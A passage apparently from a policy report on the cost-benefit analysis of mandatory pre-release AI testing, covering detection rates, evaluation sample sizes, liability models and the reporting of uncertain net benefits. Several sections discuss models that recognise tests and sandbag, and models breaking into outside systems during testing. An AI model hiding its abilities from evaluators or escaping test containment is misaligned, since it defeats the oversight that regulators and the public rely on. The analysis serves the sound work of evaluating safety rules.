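The test is worth about $0.76 billion before its costs. If testing and delay cost $0.3 billion, the net gain is about $0.46 billion. A perfect test would be worth $1.2 billion, the whole expected loss from dangerous models, so no test of this kind is worth more than that. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* uses "expected value of perfect information" for the value of learning everything and "expected value of sample information" for the value of one particular set of data.

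Write p for the share of models that are dangerous, d for the detection rate, f for the false-alarm rate, L for the loss from a dangerous model, V for the value of a safe one and c for the cost of testing. As long as society would otherwise release the model, the net gain is:

net gain = p × d × L − (1 − p) × f × V − c

At a detection rate of 40%, the same test loses about $0.02 billion. It breaks even at about 41%.

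Each percentage point added to the detection rate is worth $12 million here, while each point added to the false-alarm rate costs nearly $20 million, because safe models outnumber dangerous ones by 49 to 1. A stricter test can therefore be worth less. If testers made the test easier to fail and both rates rose by ten points, its value would fall by $76 million.

A faster test can also be worth more than a more accurate one. A quick test that catches only 65% of dangerous models but costs $0.1 billion would gain $0.48 billion, slightly more than the slower test that catches 80%. Chemical regulators face the same choice, and *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty* weighs the uncertainty, duration and cost of toxicity tests against each other.

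The case also assumes that a model that fails the test is never released. In practice, a developer can often repair the model and release it later. If a false alarm costs $0.2 billion in repairs and delay instead of the full $2 billion, the test breaks even at a detection rate of 27%, even if the dangerous models it catches never become useful.

### When a result changes the decision

With these figures, releasing a model is worthwhile as long as its probability of being dangerous is below 3.2%. A model that fails the test has a 14% chance of being dangerous, so society should hold it back. A model that passes has a chance of about 0.5%. The starting figure of 2% was already below the limit, so society would have released the model without a test. A pass therefore doesn't change the decision, and the test has value only when a model fails. If the detection rate were below about 16%, even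 a model that failed would have less than a 3.2% chance of being dangerous, and society should ignore the result.

The starting probability therefore matters as much as the quality of the test. In the table, only the share of dangerous models changes. Values are in billions of dollars per model.

| Dangerous share | Best choice without a test | Value without a test | Value with the test, before its cost | Net gain from testing |
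|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Release | 1.69 | 1.73 | −0.26 |
| 2% | Release | 0.76 | 1.52 | +0.46 |
| 5% | Hold back | 0 | 1.11 | +0.81 |
| 10% | Hold back | 0 | 0.42 | +0.12 |
| 15% | Hold back | 0 | 0 | −0.30 |

The test is worth its cost when the share of models that are dangerous is between about 1% and 11%. Below that range, dangerous models are so rare that false alarms and delay cost more than the harm avoided. Between about 11% and 13%, the test still improves the decision, but by less than it costs. Above about 13%, even a model that passes the test is too risky to release, so the test doesn't change the decision. Someone who is sure that frontier models are safe and someone who is sure that they are deadly can therefore both consistently think testing is a waste of money.

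But the table assumes that whoever decides takes the $60 billion loss into account. A developer that bears almost none of that loss would release its models even at a dangerous share of 15%, and society would lose $7.3 billion per model on average. A mandatory test that kept failed models off the market would cut society's loss to less than $0.6 billion, including the cost of testing. A binding test can therefore be very valuable under conditions where a careful regulator with full control would have no use for it.

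An official test is worth less if companies already run their own. Suppose company tests catch half of the dangerous models and block no safe ones. Only about 1% of the models that reach the official test are then dangerous, and that test loses about $13 million per model. This estimate optimistically assumes that the official test catches 80% of the dangerous models the companies missed, even though two similar tests are likely to miss the same models.

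### What a clean result proves

The 80% detection rate was an assumption. Testers observe how often a model produces harmful output in a set of trials, so their chance of catching a harmful model depends on how often it produces such output. If a single harmful output counts as a failure, a benchmark of 520 independent prompts will catch more than 99% of the models that produce harmful output once in 100 prompts, 41% of those that do so once in 1,000, and about 0.5% of those that do so once in 100,000.

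Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much a clean result, with no harmful output at all, should change someone's mind. The calculation compares two hypotheses about a model, an elevated harm rate h₁ and an acceptable one h₀. A clean result in n independent trials multiplies the odds of elevated risk by:

((1 − h₁) / (1 − h₀))ⁿ

Kaur usually sets the acceptable rate at half the elevated one because safety reports most commonly claim a 50% reduction. With 520 prompts (the size of AdvBench, a public benchmark) and an elevated rate of 1%, a clean result cuts the odds of elevated risk to about a fourteenth of their previous value. If the elevated rate is 0.1%, the odds fall only to 77% of that value, so a reader who put the probability of elevated risk at 2% before the test should lower it to about 1.5%.

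The number of clean trials needed depends on the decision. In the table's 10% row, a pass must lower the probability of danger to below 3.2%, which means cutting the odds to 30% of their starting value. By Kaur's formula, that takes about 240 clean trials if dangerous models misbehave in 1% of trials, and about 240,000 if they misbehave in one trial in 100,000. Kaur finds that with a budget of 100,000 trials, a clean result cannot even halve the odds once the harm rate falls below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur's audit of eight evaluation suites finds them adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

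Kaur argues that if the rate of assistance with biological or chemical weapons falls below that boundary, a larger benchmark will not help and regulators need another kind of evidence. Kaur does not claim that the rate is that low, because such rates are contested and largely unmeasured.

This limit matters most for rules that forbid release until a model passes, such as the later stage of Hassabis's plan. These rules rely on a clean result to justify release, which it cannot do for rare harms. Under a voluntary review, developers release a model unless the review finds a problem, so less depends on a clean result. However, the review still has to find the dangerous models.

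Better testers can greatly improve the odds. Kaur gives a hypothetical example of a skilled attack campaign that gets harmful output from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If one such campaign fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall to a ninth of what they were, the same reduction as from roughly 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of one in 1,000. A high attack success rate proves little on its own, because a campaign that succeeds against 90% of both dangerous and safe models gives no evidence of which kind a model is.

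### Models that recognise a test

All of this assumes that a model behaves the same way in the test as it will in use. Some models can tell when they are being evaluated and deliberately underperform, a possibility Kaur treats as established. More trials help much less in that case, because if the model adopts one strategy for the whole evaluation, later trials mostly repeat what the first one showed.

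*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) gives a lower bound on the error of any evaluator who sees only a model's outputs. If safe and unsafe models are equally likely at the start, then:

chance of a wrong verdict ≥ (1 − TV) / 2

TV stands for total variation distance, a measure of how differently the two models behave in the test. It is 1 if their results never overlap and 0 if they follow the same distribution. At 0, the evaluator can only guess which model is which, however long the test runs.

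The bound also means that the detection rate cannot exceed the false-alarm rate by more than TV. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, the test in the worked case needs a detection rate of 41% to break even, so TV must be at least 0.31.

If a quarter of dangerous models recognise the test and behave like safe ones, so that only 10% of that quarter fail, the detection rate drops from 80% to 62.5% and the net gain falls from $0.46 billion to $0.25 billion. The test remains worth its cost until about 55% of dangerous models do this. A regulator who ignores this behaviour will overstate the test's benefit, and by more as models get better at telling tests from real use.

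The bound applies only to evaluators who see only a model's outputs. Evaluators with access to training records or internal workings might be able to tell apart two models that answer every question alike, which is a reason for a testing rule to require such access. That requirement would also raise the rule's cost, since developers guard this information closely.

### What testers have found

Real findings are a weak guide to the rates in the formula, because two analysts who agree on every technical fact about a finding could still classify it differently. For example, Anthropic's own preparations did not prevent the bypass of Fable's safeguards that led to the June 2026 suspension, so the bypass looks like a miss. But if weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, as Anthropic reported, a pre-release test that blocked Fable over the bypass would have been close to a false alarm.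 Officials evidently disagreed.

The finding led to a repair, but because it came after release, users went 19 days without the model. The same discovery a month earlier might have disrupted them less, and an assessment could count the difference as a benefit of testing sooner.

An analyst would most like to know how often a finding before release changes the release, but cannot work this out from individual cases or from companies' safety reports. Those reports mostly accompany models that the companies released, so readers see many passes and few of the models that a developer delayed, retrained or dropped. A problem that testers found and the developer fixed may appear in the final report as a pass. Counting published failures would therefore understate the effect of testing, but counting every problem that testers mention would overstate it, because developers would have fixed some of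 those problems anyway.

A regulator could collect the missing data cheaply by asking, after each test, what the testers found, what the developer had planned to do before the test, and what it did afterward. Without the earlier plan, nobody can tell whether the test changed what the developer did.

### Accidents during testing

When a model under test breaks into another organisation's systems, as Claude models did in the cases that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, the damage belongs in the cost term:

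c = staff and computing + cost of delay + (probability of an accident × damage)

An accident with a 10% chance of causing $100 million in damage adds only $10 million to the expected cost of a test, too little to matter when the test gains $464 million. Accidents on that scale are a reason to spend more on containment rather than to forgo testing.

The result could change if a test caused the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. If only dangerous models can do this, and the damage is the same $60 billion, the test loses its advantage over untested release when about 39% of dangerous models cause the catastrophe during testing. That threshold is high, but it assumes the model would otherwise be released untested. If society would otherwise have held the model back, or never run it with access to real tools, the test itself creates the danger, and a much lower accident rate would make the test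 a net loss.

An analyst should not count an accident against a testing rule if the company would have run the test anyway. Some of the remaining damage might still have happened later without the test, if a model that broke into a system during a test would have done the same when a customer used it. A model's escape from a test is also more convincing evidence of what it can do than any score.

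However, making a test more accurate can make it harder to contain. A test that gives an agent realistic tools and a realistic network is harder for the model to recognise and better predicts how it will behave after release, but it also puts fewer barriers between the agent and other people's computers. A sealed environment is safer, but the model may recognise it as a test and behave well for that reason.

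### Who acts on the result

A developer that bears little of the damage may learn that its model is harmful and release it anyway. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) studies this problem with an economic model. One developer has already designed an algorithm and can sell it in two periods, the short run and the long run. Each user harms everyone else by an uncertain amount, and the total harm grows with the number of users. The developer bears at most as much of this harm as a single household and is more optimistic about the risk than society is.

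In the first period, the developer can sell to everyone or run a beta test, releasing the algorithm to a limited group. A larger group makes the test more likely to reveal something about the harm, but exposes more people to it. In the second period, the developer can expand the release or withdraw the algorithm.

Suppose a million households each get $100 of value from an algorithm, and the developer captures that value in the price. The algorithm does either $20 or $380 of total harm to society per user, with equal probability. The average harm is $200, so releasing the algorithm untested loses $100 per user on average. A beta test on 10,000 households costs society $1 million on average. If the test reveals which level of harm is the true one, society can keep the algorithm if the harm is $20, for a net benefit of $80 per user, and withdraw it if the harm is $380. That is worth $40 per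 household on average, or $40 million in all.

Testing alone does not secure that gain. A developer that learns of the $380 still collects $100 per user and bears a tiny fraction of a cent of the harm, so it has no reason to act on the result and releases the algorithm.

A developer that is liable for all the harm will withdraw the bad algorithm, because the expected bill of $380 exceeds the $100 price. Guerreiro and colleagues show that full liability leads to the right decisions on both testing and release if developers and society agree about the risks. But an optimistic developer that expects an average bill of $50 will skip the test and sell to everyone at once.

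Limited liability is also a problem, because a developer that can lose no more than its revenue expects to pay either $20 or $100, or $60 on average, and again sells at once. A tax on expected harm could correct for a developer's optimism if the regulator knew what the developer believed, but developers would pretend to be pessimists to pay less.

The policy that works in the 2026 version has two stages. The regulator first either allows release or limits the algorithm to a beta test of a set size, then uses the result to approve wider release or order a withdrawal. An optimistic developer always wants to sell at least as much as the regulator allows, so the regulator does not need to know what the developer believes. In the model, this policy reaches the social optimum even with limited liability, so adding liability would not improve the outcome.

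Earlier versions of the paper reached a different conclusion. In November 2023, Guerreiro and colleagues found that regulatory approval was insufficient, and that mandatory testing combined with liability came close to the optimum even when liability was capped. In that version, a test left no uncertainty about the harm. In the invented example, a developer that knows its algorithm does $380 of harm expects to lose all $100 of its revenue, so it gains nothing from a release. In the newer version, some uncertainty remains after the test, and capped liability then fails in the second period too. Kellogg Insight's *The Dos and Don'ts of Regulating AI*, a popular summary of the research, still gives the 2023 recommendation.

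The more important change is that the developer no longer chooses how novel, and therefore how risky, an algorithm to build, as it did in the 2023 version. In the September 2024 version, Guerreiro and colleagues found that testing and approval led to the right release decision for any given algorithm, but that developers could still build algorithms that were too risky. They called the policy second best. By March 2025 the abstract described a two-stage policy that reached the optimum, and in the 2026 version the algorithm already exists when the model begins. Approval now looks better mainly because the model leaves out the developer's choice of risk. Frontier developers do choose how ambitious a system to build, so liability may still serve a purpose that the newest version omits.

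The newest version also measures welfare using the regulator's beliefs, so if the regulator is too pessimistic, the "optimal" policy will hold back good products. This version also leaves out fixed testing costs. In the worked case above, a fixed cost of $0.3 billion determines whether a weak test is worth running.

Two further assumptions matter more for frontier models. The first is that a release can be reversed. If it cannot, there is no second stage, and Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that the regulator should permit or forbid the release based on what it knows at the start. This applies when a developer publishes its model for anyone to download, because it cannot recall the copies. The second assumption is that harm grows in proportion to the number of users, which makes a small beta test nearly safe. Guerreiro and colleagues cite the example of Anthropic, which restricted access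 to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 to learn about the risks before a wider release. The assumption fits political polarisation or fraud, but a single agent under test can break into a stranger's network, and a small group of users gives much less protection against that kind of harm.

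## How to report a range that includes a net loss

After estimating how often tests catch dangerous models, how long they delay safe ones and how often they go wrong, an analyst still has to summarize the results in a few figures that a legislator can read. The same estimates can make a rule look like a gain or a loss, depending on which figures the analyst chooses.

### The example rule

Suppose a government is considering a law that would require frontier developers to pass an official test before each release. Its analysts think the world could be in one of four states. All the numbers are invented, and amounts are in billions of dollars a year.

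| State | Probability | Outcome without the rule | Outcome with the rule | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule backfires | 10% | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Tests change nothing | 50% | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Tests prevent moderate harm | 30% | −4 | −3 | +1 |
| Tests prevent large harm | 10% | −43 | −3 | +40 |

The rule costs $3 billion a year in testing, delay and lost products. If it backfires, it also adds $7 billion of harm, for example because developers move to countries where their models are easier to steal. In the last two states the tests prevent all of the harm, which is a generous assumption.

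The probabilities describe uncertainty about which state is real. They do not mean that a $43 billion disaster happens one year in ten. The $43 billion could itself be an average, such as a 1% chance each year of a catastrophe costing $4.3 trillion, in which case people could live in that state for decades without knowing it.

The mean, or expected value, weights each net benefit by its probability:

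0.10 × (−10) + 0.50 × (−3) + 0.30 × 1 + 0.10 × 40 = +1.8

The median is −3, the outcome at which the probabilities, added from worst outcome to best, first reach 50%. The probability of loss is 60%, the sum of the first two rows. The 5th percentile is −10 and the 95th is +40.

### What each figure leaves out

Supporters of this rule can truthfully say that it is worth $1.8 billion a year, while opponents can truthfully say that it will probably lose money and that the median result is a loss of $3 billion.

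The mean is a gain of $1.8 billion, but none of the four states produces that result. The large-harm state adds $4 billion to the mean and the other three together subtract $2.2 billion, so the supporter's figure is positive only because of a state to which the analysts give a 10% chance. Readers can't tell this from the mean alone.

The median has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't depend on how large the extreme outcomes are. It would still be −3 if the gain in the last state were $40 trillion, or if the backfire cost $10 trillion. The probability of loss doesn't depend on size either, and would still be 60% if the rule wasted only one dollar in each losing case and saved a city in the others.

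The range from −10 to +40 gives the extremes, but there is an 80% chance that the net benefit is either −3 or +1. Many readers will assume that the truth is probably near the midpoint of +15, though no possible outcome is close to it. The range also depends heavily on which percentiles the analyst picks. From the 15th to the 85th percentile, it runs only from −3 to +1, which leaves out −10 and +40, the outcomes that people are most likely to argue about.

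Some summaries give a ratio of benefits to costs instead. If the analyst counts the harm from a backfire as a cost, average benefits are $5.5 billion and average costs $3.7 billion, a ratio of about 1.5. If the analyst subtracts that harm from the benefits, the ratio is 1.6. The net benefit is $1.8 billion either way, so it is the safer figure to report.

### A range that includes zero

A rule can have a large effect even when its estimated range includes zero, though people often read such a range as a finding of no effect. The example rule has an effect in all four states, and in two of them the effect is at least $10 billion a year.

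If a rule's estimated net benefit lies between −$10 million and +$10 million, that is good evidence that the rule has little net effect. A much wider range that also includes zero means that the rule may do a great deal of net good or net harm, and nobody knows which.

The confusion comes partly from statistics, where researchers call a result "not significant" when their data are compatible with an effect of zero. The same data may be equally compatible with a large gain or a large loss, so the label describes the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect.

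In this example, rejecting the rule leaves society with more uncertainty than adopting it, because the loss without the rule could be anywhere from zero to $43 billion a year. The average loss is also higher without the rule, at $5.5 billion a year compared with $3.7 billion with it.

### Where a range comes from

Two ranges with the same endpoints can mean different things. A statistical confidence interval comes from a sample. Suppose that an analyst surveys 100 businesses and finds that they spend an average of 120 hours on a risk assessment, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much businesses differ) of 40 hours. The 95% confidence interval is:

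120 ± 1.96 × 40 / √100, or about 112 to 128 hours

If someone repeated the survey many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true average. Surveying 400 businesses would halve the width. But the interval reflects only the chance involved in which businesses were surveyed, so it would be just as narrow if every business had exaggerated its hours.

A range based on expert judgement describes what an expert believes. For example, an expert might be 90% sure that a testing rule would prevent between 5% and 60% of the harm from cyberattacks. Asking 300 more experts might not narrow that range, because they may all lack the same evidence. The analyst should also separate each expert's own uncertainty from the disagreement between experts, since experts can all be confident and still contradict each other.

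A set of scenarios may have no probabilities. An analyst might estimate what a rule would do if China adopted similar tests and if it did not, without claiming to know which is more likely. Nobody can calculate a mean, a median or a probability of loss from such a set. If the example rule's table had no probability column, a reader could see that two of the four states produce a net loss, but could not conclude that the chance of a loss is 50%.

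The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has used all three kinds of range to estimate how many deaths cleaner air prevents. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026) recount in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* that the agency calculated confidence bounds from health studies and worked with the White House budget office to collect expert judgements on how fine particles affect death rates. It also reported separate results from two major studies and told readers not to average them, because it did not know which was more likely to be right. The two studies used in its 2024 proposal on gas turbines covered 1.6 million adults and 68.5 million older Americans on Medicare, according to *Counting the Benefits of Clean Air Regulations* in Issues in Science and Technology. With samples that large, sampling error cannot explain much of the difference between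 the results.

An assessment of an AI rule will usually need three kinds of range. Hours of work can be estimated from a survey and the chance of a catastrophe by experts, while scenarios may cover how foreign governments respond. The analyst should label each range by type, because a reader who sees "−10 to +40" without a label may take it for a statistical result.

### Sensitivity analysis and switching values

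In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst changes an assumption, recalculates the net benefit and records the difference. The simplest version changes one assumption at a time and holds the others fixed. The low and high values for each assumption should be ones that an informed person might defend. Changing every input by 10% would understate the uncertainty about a probability for which expert estimates differ by a factor of a thousand.

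A switching value is the value of an assumption at which the net benefit changes sign. Gibson and Tang include this approach, under the name breakeven analysis, among those they consider for AI rules. For the probability of the large-harm state, call it q, the other three states have to share the remaining probability. If they keep their proportions to each other, their average net benefit is −2.2 / 0.9, or about −2.44, and the analyst solves:

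40q − 2.44(1 − q) = 0

The example rule has a positive mean net benefit if the probability of the large-harm state is above about 5.8%, and a negative one if it is below. The table repeats this calculation under other assumptions, with dollar amounts in billions per year.

| Assumption | Value used | Values tried | Mean net benefit | Switching value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the large-harm state | 10% | 1% to 19% | −2.0 to +5.6 | 5.8% |
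| Probability of a backfire | 10% | 2% to 30% | +2.8 to −0.8 | 24% |
| Annual cost of the rule | 3 | 1 to 6 | +3.8 to −1.2 | 4.8 |
| Share of harm that tests prevent in the last two states | 100% | 100% to 50% | +1.8 to −1.0 | 67% |

Few people can say whether the probability of the large-harm state is 8% or 12%, but many may be willing to say whether it is above or below the switching value of 5.8%. If everyone consulted puts it on the same side, their disagreement about the exact figure does not affect the sign of the mean net benefit. If their estimates fall on both sides, as 1% and 19% do, the sign depends on whose estimate the analyst uses.

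Changing one assumption at a time can make a result look more robust than it is. If the probability of the large-harm state falls to 7%, the mean is still +$0.5 billion. If the tests prevent only 80% of the harm, the mean is still +$0.7 billion. If both are true, the mean is −$0.3 billion. An analyst should therefore also test combinations, especially of assumptions that could fail for the same reason. For example, if models hide their abilities during tests, the tests could prevent a smaller share of the harm, and more developers could release a dangerous model believing it is safe.

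### Expert elicitation

Analysts usually have to ask experts for the probabilities of unprecedented harms, and expert elicitation is a structured way to do so. The analyst first replaces a vague question, such as "How dangerous is frontier AI?", with one that has a definite answer, such as "How much damage will models released between 2027 and 2031 do to American hospitals, in dollars?"

The analyst then picks experts who know different parts of the problem, such as security researchers, biologists, insurers and people who have worked at AI companies. The analyst publishes the experts' financial interests and gives them all the same summary of the evidence. The interviewer asks for a very low and a very high value before asking for a best guess, because people who name a best guess first tend to choose limits too close to it. The experts then explain their answers to each other and revise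 them in private, so that nobody has to back down in front of colleagues.

Practice questions can show whether the experts are overconfident. If an expert gives 90% ranges for 20 quantities that the analyst can look up, about 18 of the ranges should contain the true value. If only ten do, the expert's ranges are too narrow, and the analyst can widen them or give that expert's answers less weight. This check works less well for rare catastrophes, because an expert who is good at estimating last year's ransomware losses may have no special skill at telling a risk of one in 100 from one in 10,000.

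The way an analyst combines experts' probabilities can determine whether the estimated net benefit is positive or negative. Suppose one expert puts the probability of the large-harm state at 1% and another at 19%. The ordinary average is 10%, which gives a mean net benefit of +$1.8 billion a year. The geometric mean (the square root of the two numbers multiplied together) is 4.4%, which gives −$0.6 billion. Analysts use both kinds of average, and neither is obviously right when two experts disagree this much. The mean net benefit is −$2 billion a year using the first expert's probability and +$5.6 billion using the second's, and a summary should report both results alongside any average.

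### Simulation with correlated inputs

When a calculation has many uncertain inputs, analysts often use a computer simulation. They assign probabilities to each input's possible values, draw one value for each input at random and calculate the net benefit. After repeating this thousands of times, they can count the runs that end in a loss and find the mean, median and percentiles of the net benefit.

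The usual mistake is to draw every input independently. Suppose the annual probability of a disaster is either 0.1% or 1%, the damage would be either $1 trillion or $10 trillion, and the two values of each input are equally likely. A rule that costs $3 billion a year would prevent a tenth of the expected damage. The results below, in billions of dollars a year, differ only in how the two inputs are linked.

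| Link between probability and damage | Possible net benefits | Mean | Probability of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.9, −2 (twice as likely), +7 | +0.03 | 75% |
| High with high, low with low | −2.9, +7 | +2.05 | 50% |
| High with low, low with high | −2 | −2.0 | 100% |

Changing only the link between the two inputs moves the rule from a certain loss to a substantial average gain, even though the estimate for each input stays the same. An analyst could defend any of the three rows. More capable models might make disasters both more likely and larger, which supports the second row. But small accidents are more common than large ones in most industries, which supports the third.

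The probability and the damage are linked because both depend on how capable the models turn out to be. A simulation can account for this by first drawing a level of capability, then drawing the probability and the damage from ranges that suit that level. The value of a month's delay should depend on the same capability draw.

Running a simulation more times reduces only the simulation's own random error. With 100 draws from the example rule's four states, the simulated mean would typically miss the true mean of +$1.8 billion by about $1.3 billion, and with 10,000 draws by about $0.13 billion. A million draws would give the mean almost exactly, but would not show whether 10% was the right probability for the large-harm state.

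### Manski's case against false certainty

Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, has argued for decades that policy analysts claim to know more than they do. *Policy analysis with incredible certitude* (2011) describes six ways they do this. Two are already easy to find in the debate over AI. "Duelling certitudes" are confident predictions that contradict each other because they rest on different assumptions, such as a company's forecast that a rule will cripple innovation and a campaigner's forecast that it will prevent a catastrophe. "Wishful extrapolation" applies a result to a setting where it may not hold, such as assuming that a model that behaved well in a test will behave well everywhere. The other four are conventional certitude (everyone accepts a number out of habit), illogical certitude, media overreach, and confusing science with advocacy.

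Manski distinguishes two sources of uncertainty that analysts tend to conflate. One is statistical imprecision, which Manski (2026) said in a speech accepting a Frontiers of Knowledge award disappears in large samples. The other is weak data or weak knowledge of how the world works, which can remain however large the sample is. Researchers routinely measure and report statistical imprecision, but the uncertainty from weak data or knowledge is often larger.

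When a range comes from missing answers, collecting more data may not narrow it. Suppose a regulator reviews 100 models and asks each developer whether the review changed its release plans. Eighty reply, and 20 of those say yes. If none of the developers that didn't reply changed their plans, reviews changed 20% of releases. If all of them did, the figure is 40%. Reviewing 10,000 models would leave the same range if the proportions of answers stayed the same. An analyst can report a single figure of 25% only by assuming that the developers that didn't reply resemble those that did. That assumption is doubtful, because developers that ignored a warning have an obvious reason not to reply.

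Manski recommends reporting the range, which he calls a bound, and then showing which extra assumptions would narrow it. Stronger assumptions give more precise conclusions, but fewer people will believe them, so each reader can stop at the last assumption they find believable. For the example rule, someone who assumes only that one of the four states is true can conclude that the net benefit lies between −$10 billion and +$40 billion a year. If they also accept that the large-harm state has a probability between 1% and 19%, and accept the proportions among the other three, the mean lies between −$2.0 billion and +$5.6 billion. To be sure that the mean is positive, they would have to assume that the probability of the large-harm state is above 5.8%.

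Bounds on an AI rule's net benefit are sometimes too wide to guide a decision, but narrowing them with a guess gives no better guidance and makes the guess harder to see. A more serious problem is that officials who receive a wide range may quote whichever end suits them. Bounds also depend on assumptions, and the net benefit in a fifth state that nobody thought of could lie outside them. Manski's approach is therefore more useful for showing where a conclusion comes from than for guaranteeing that the truth lies inside the range.

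In the speech, he observed that data and believable assumptions often don't show which of two policies is better, so the decision-maker has to choose under uncertainty. He does not claim that better bounds would settle the choice.

### The EPA's decision to stop valuing health benefits

In January 2026 the EPA issued new limits on nitrogen oxides from gas turbines, which power some data centres, without putting a dollar value on the uncertain health benefits. Nitrogen oxides help to form ozone and fine particles, which damage the lungs and heart. The agency's analysis of the final rule described the diseases and counted the tons of pollution. When the agency proposed stricter limits in 2024, it valued the long-term health benefits at up to $670 million, according to E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*.

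In that analysis, the EPA (2026) argued that its past figures had given the public "a false sense of precision". It had often multiplied the tons of pollution avoided by a national average benefit per ton, although the true benefit depends on the weather, air chemistry and how many people live downwind. It also argued that health effects become more uncertain as the air gets cleaner, and that it might need to treat reductions below the national air-quality standard separately. It promised to keep counting emissions and to resume dollar estimates when it trusted its models. A spokesperson told Axios that leaving out a dollar value does not mean ignoring health effects.

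The complaint about precision has some basis. When the EPA tightened its standard for fine particles in 2024, it announced benefits of "as much as $77" for every dollar spent, a figure from the top of its range. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Valuing the Benefits of Reducing Fine Particles* (2026) is sympathetic to the view that the agency used to exaggerate these benefits, but argues that removing them altogether is not the solution.

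Joseph Goffman, who ran the EPA's air office under President Biden, pointed out that the agency could give a range, as it had done before (reported in Hirji, *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits*). Hubbell and Krupnick add that the EPA's software has long produced percentiles as well as single figures, and that panels of outside scientists repeatedly reviewed and supported its methods. Hubbell led the team that built the software, so he is partly defending his own work. But their account of the older analyses contradicts the agency's claim that it used to give single figures instead of ranges.

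The agency also treated costs and benefits differently. It estimated that the rule would save turbine operators $34 million to $87 million at a 3% discount rate, and $6 million to $28 million at 7%. Those ranges depend on whether operators build two or four turbines of a new, more efficient type every five years, which the agency admitted was uncertain. It gave no range for errors in the cost estimates, only a short paragraph warning that they might be too high. Richard Revesz, a law professor at New York University, told KIOS that benefits are easier to ignore when only the costs have a dollar figure.

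The EPA's tables show that even the direction of the health effect is uncertain. The rule tightens the limit for some turbines and relaxes it for the new type. Over the years to 2032, total nitrogen oxide emissions fall by 765 tons if operators build two of the new turbines every five years and rise by 220 tons if they build four. The second case also has the larger savings. A summary that paired the $87 million saving with the 765-ton reduction would combine results that cannot both occur in the agency's model.

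An agency that distrusts its estimate of the harm per ton can still report a switching value, the harm per ton at which the net benefit is zero. In the two-turbine case, each year's new turbines save a net $10.4 million over their 30-year lives at a 3% discount rate, and emit 47 more tons a year than the turbines operators would otherwise have built. Discounted at the same rate, the extra pollution is equivalent to about 920 tons today. Relaxing the limit therefore has a net benefit only if a ton does less than roughly $11,000 of harm. This threshold is the same in the four-turbine case, because the savings and the pollution both double. It leaves out any benefit from burning less fuel. Readers could judge the change for themselves by comparing the threshold with published estimates of the harm per ton.

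The EPA has since left dollar values for health out of other rules, including ones on vehicles and coal power plants, while still counting what companies save, according to a Mother Jones opinion piece, *Trump's EPA is using this sneaky tactic to let nasty industries foul* (2026). In a November estimate, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* puts the health benefits lost by repealing the greenhouse gas standards for power plants, alone, at more than double the EPA's estimated savings. Even if the true loss were half that estimate, it would still outweigh the savings.

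Lawyers writing for Mondaq (2026) caution that the EPA based the turbine limits on what technology could achieve, not on a health value of zero. That is a fair correction to some of the criticism of how the agency chose the limits, but the analysis still gives the public a dollar figure for savings with nothing to subtract from it.

Manski and the EPA both object to false precision, but only a bound shows readers how large an effect might be. An effect left blank counts as zero in the total, and zero is as precise as any other number. For the example rule, an agency that left out the prevented harms it could not measure would report the $3 billion annual cost as a certain net loss. An agency that counted the prevented harm but left out the value of products that nobody builds would overstate the net benefit for the same reason.

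### A summary table for an AI rule

The table below shows one way to summarize the example rule on a single page, with amounts in billions of dollars a year. It lists the mean beside the figures that qualify it, includes the source of the range, and gives unpriced effects their own row.

| Item | Entry for the example rule |
|---|---|
| Compared with | No rule, with companies continuing their voluntary tests |
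| Mean net benefit | +1.8 |
| Median net benefit | −3 |
| Probability of loss | 60% |
| 5th to 95th percentile | −10 to +40 |
| Source of the range | Expert judgement about four states, not a statistical confidence interval |
| What produces the mean | Large-harm state +4.0, other three states −2.2 |
| Range of expert views | Probability of the large-harm state from 1% to 19%, which gives a mean from −2.0 to +5.6 |
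| Switching values | Large-harm state 5.8%, backfire 24%, annual cost 4.8, share of harm prevented 67% |
| Assumptions that may fail together | Tests prevent all the harm in the last two states, and developers do not move abroad |
| Effects without a dollar value | Public trust in AI, concentration of the market, government power over developers |
| Most useful new evidence | Whether the probability of the large-harm state is above or below 5.8% |

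## What official guidance and courts require when a rule may do net harm

An American agency would have to defend a table like the one above to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal rules, and perhaps later in court. OMB can send a rule back if the analysis is poor, and a court can strike it down if the agency's reasoning is unsound. But a possible net loss, or even an estimated one, does not automatically stop a rule in the United States, Britain or the European Union.

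### The 2003 version of Circular A-4

OMB's instructions for regulatory impact assessments are in Circular A-4, and the version now in force dates from September 2003. Bolten (2003), in *OMB Circular No. A-4, "Regulatory Analysis"*, presented it to agencies as a refinement of best practices that OMB had published in 1996. Agencies mainly use it for "economically significant" rules. These include any rule with an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, according to *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026) from the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the part of OMB that reviews rules. Benefits count towards that figure as well as costs, so a cheap reporting rule would qualify if the agency claimed that it cut the annual probability of a $1 trillion catastrophe by one in 10,000.

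If a rule's annual effects exceed $1 billion, the agency must do a formal probability analysis. It estimates how likely the different benefits and costs are, then reports a range and central figures such as the mean and median. OMB listed this requirement among the significant changes from its earlier guidance. The example rule costs $3 billion a year, so its analysts would have to report both its positive mean and its negative median.

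The circular favours the mean because it tells agencies to assume, in general, that society is risk neutral. Under that assumption, a certain loss of $1 million is as bad as a 1% chance of losing $100 million. An agency may make a different assumption if it explains why.

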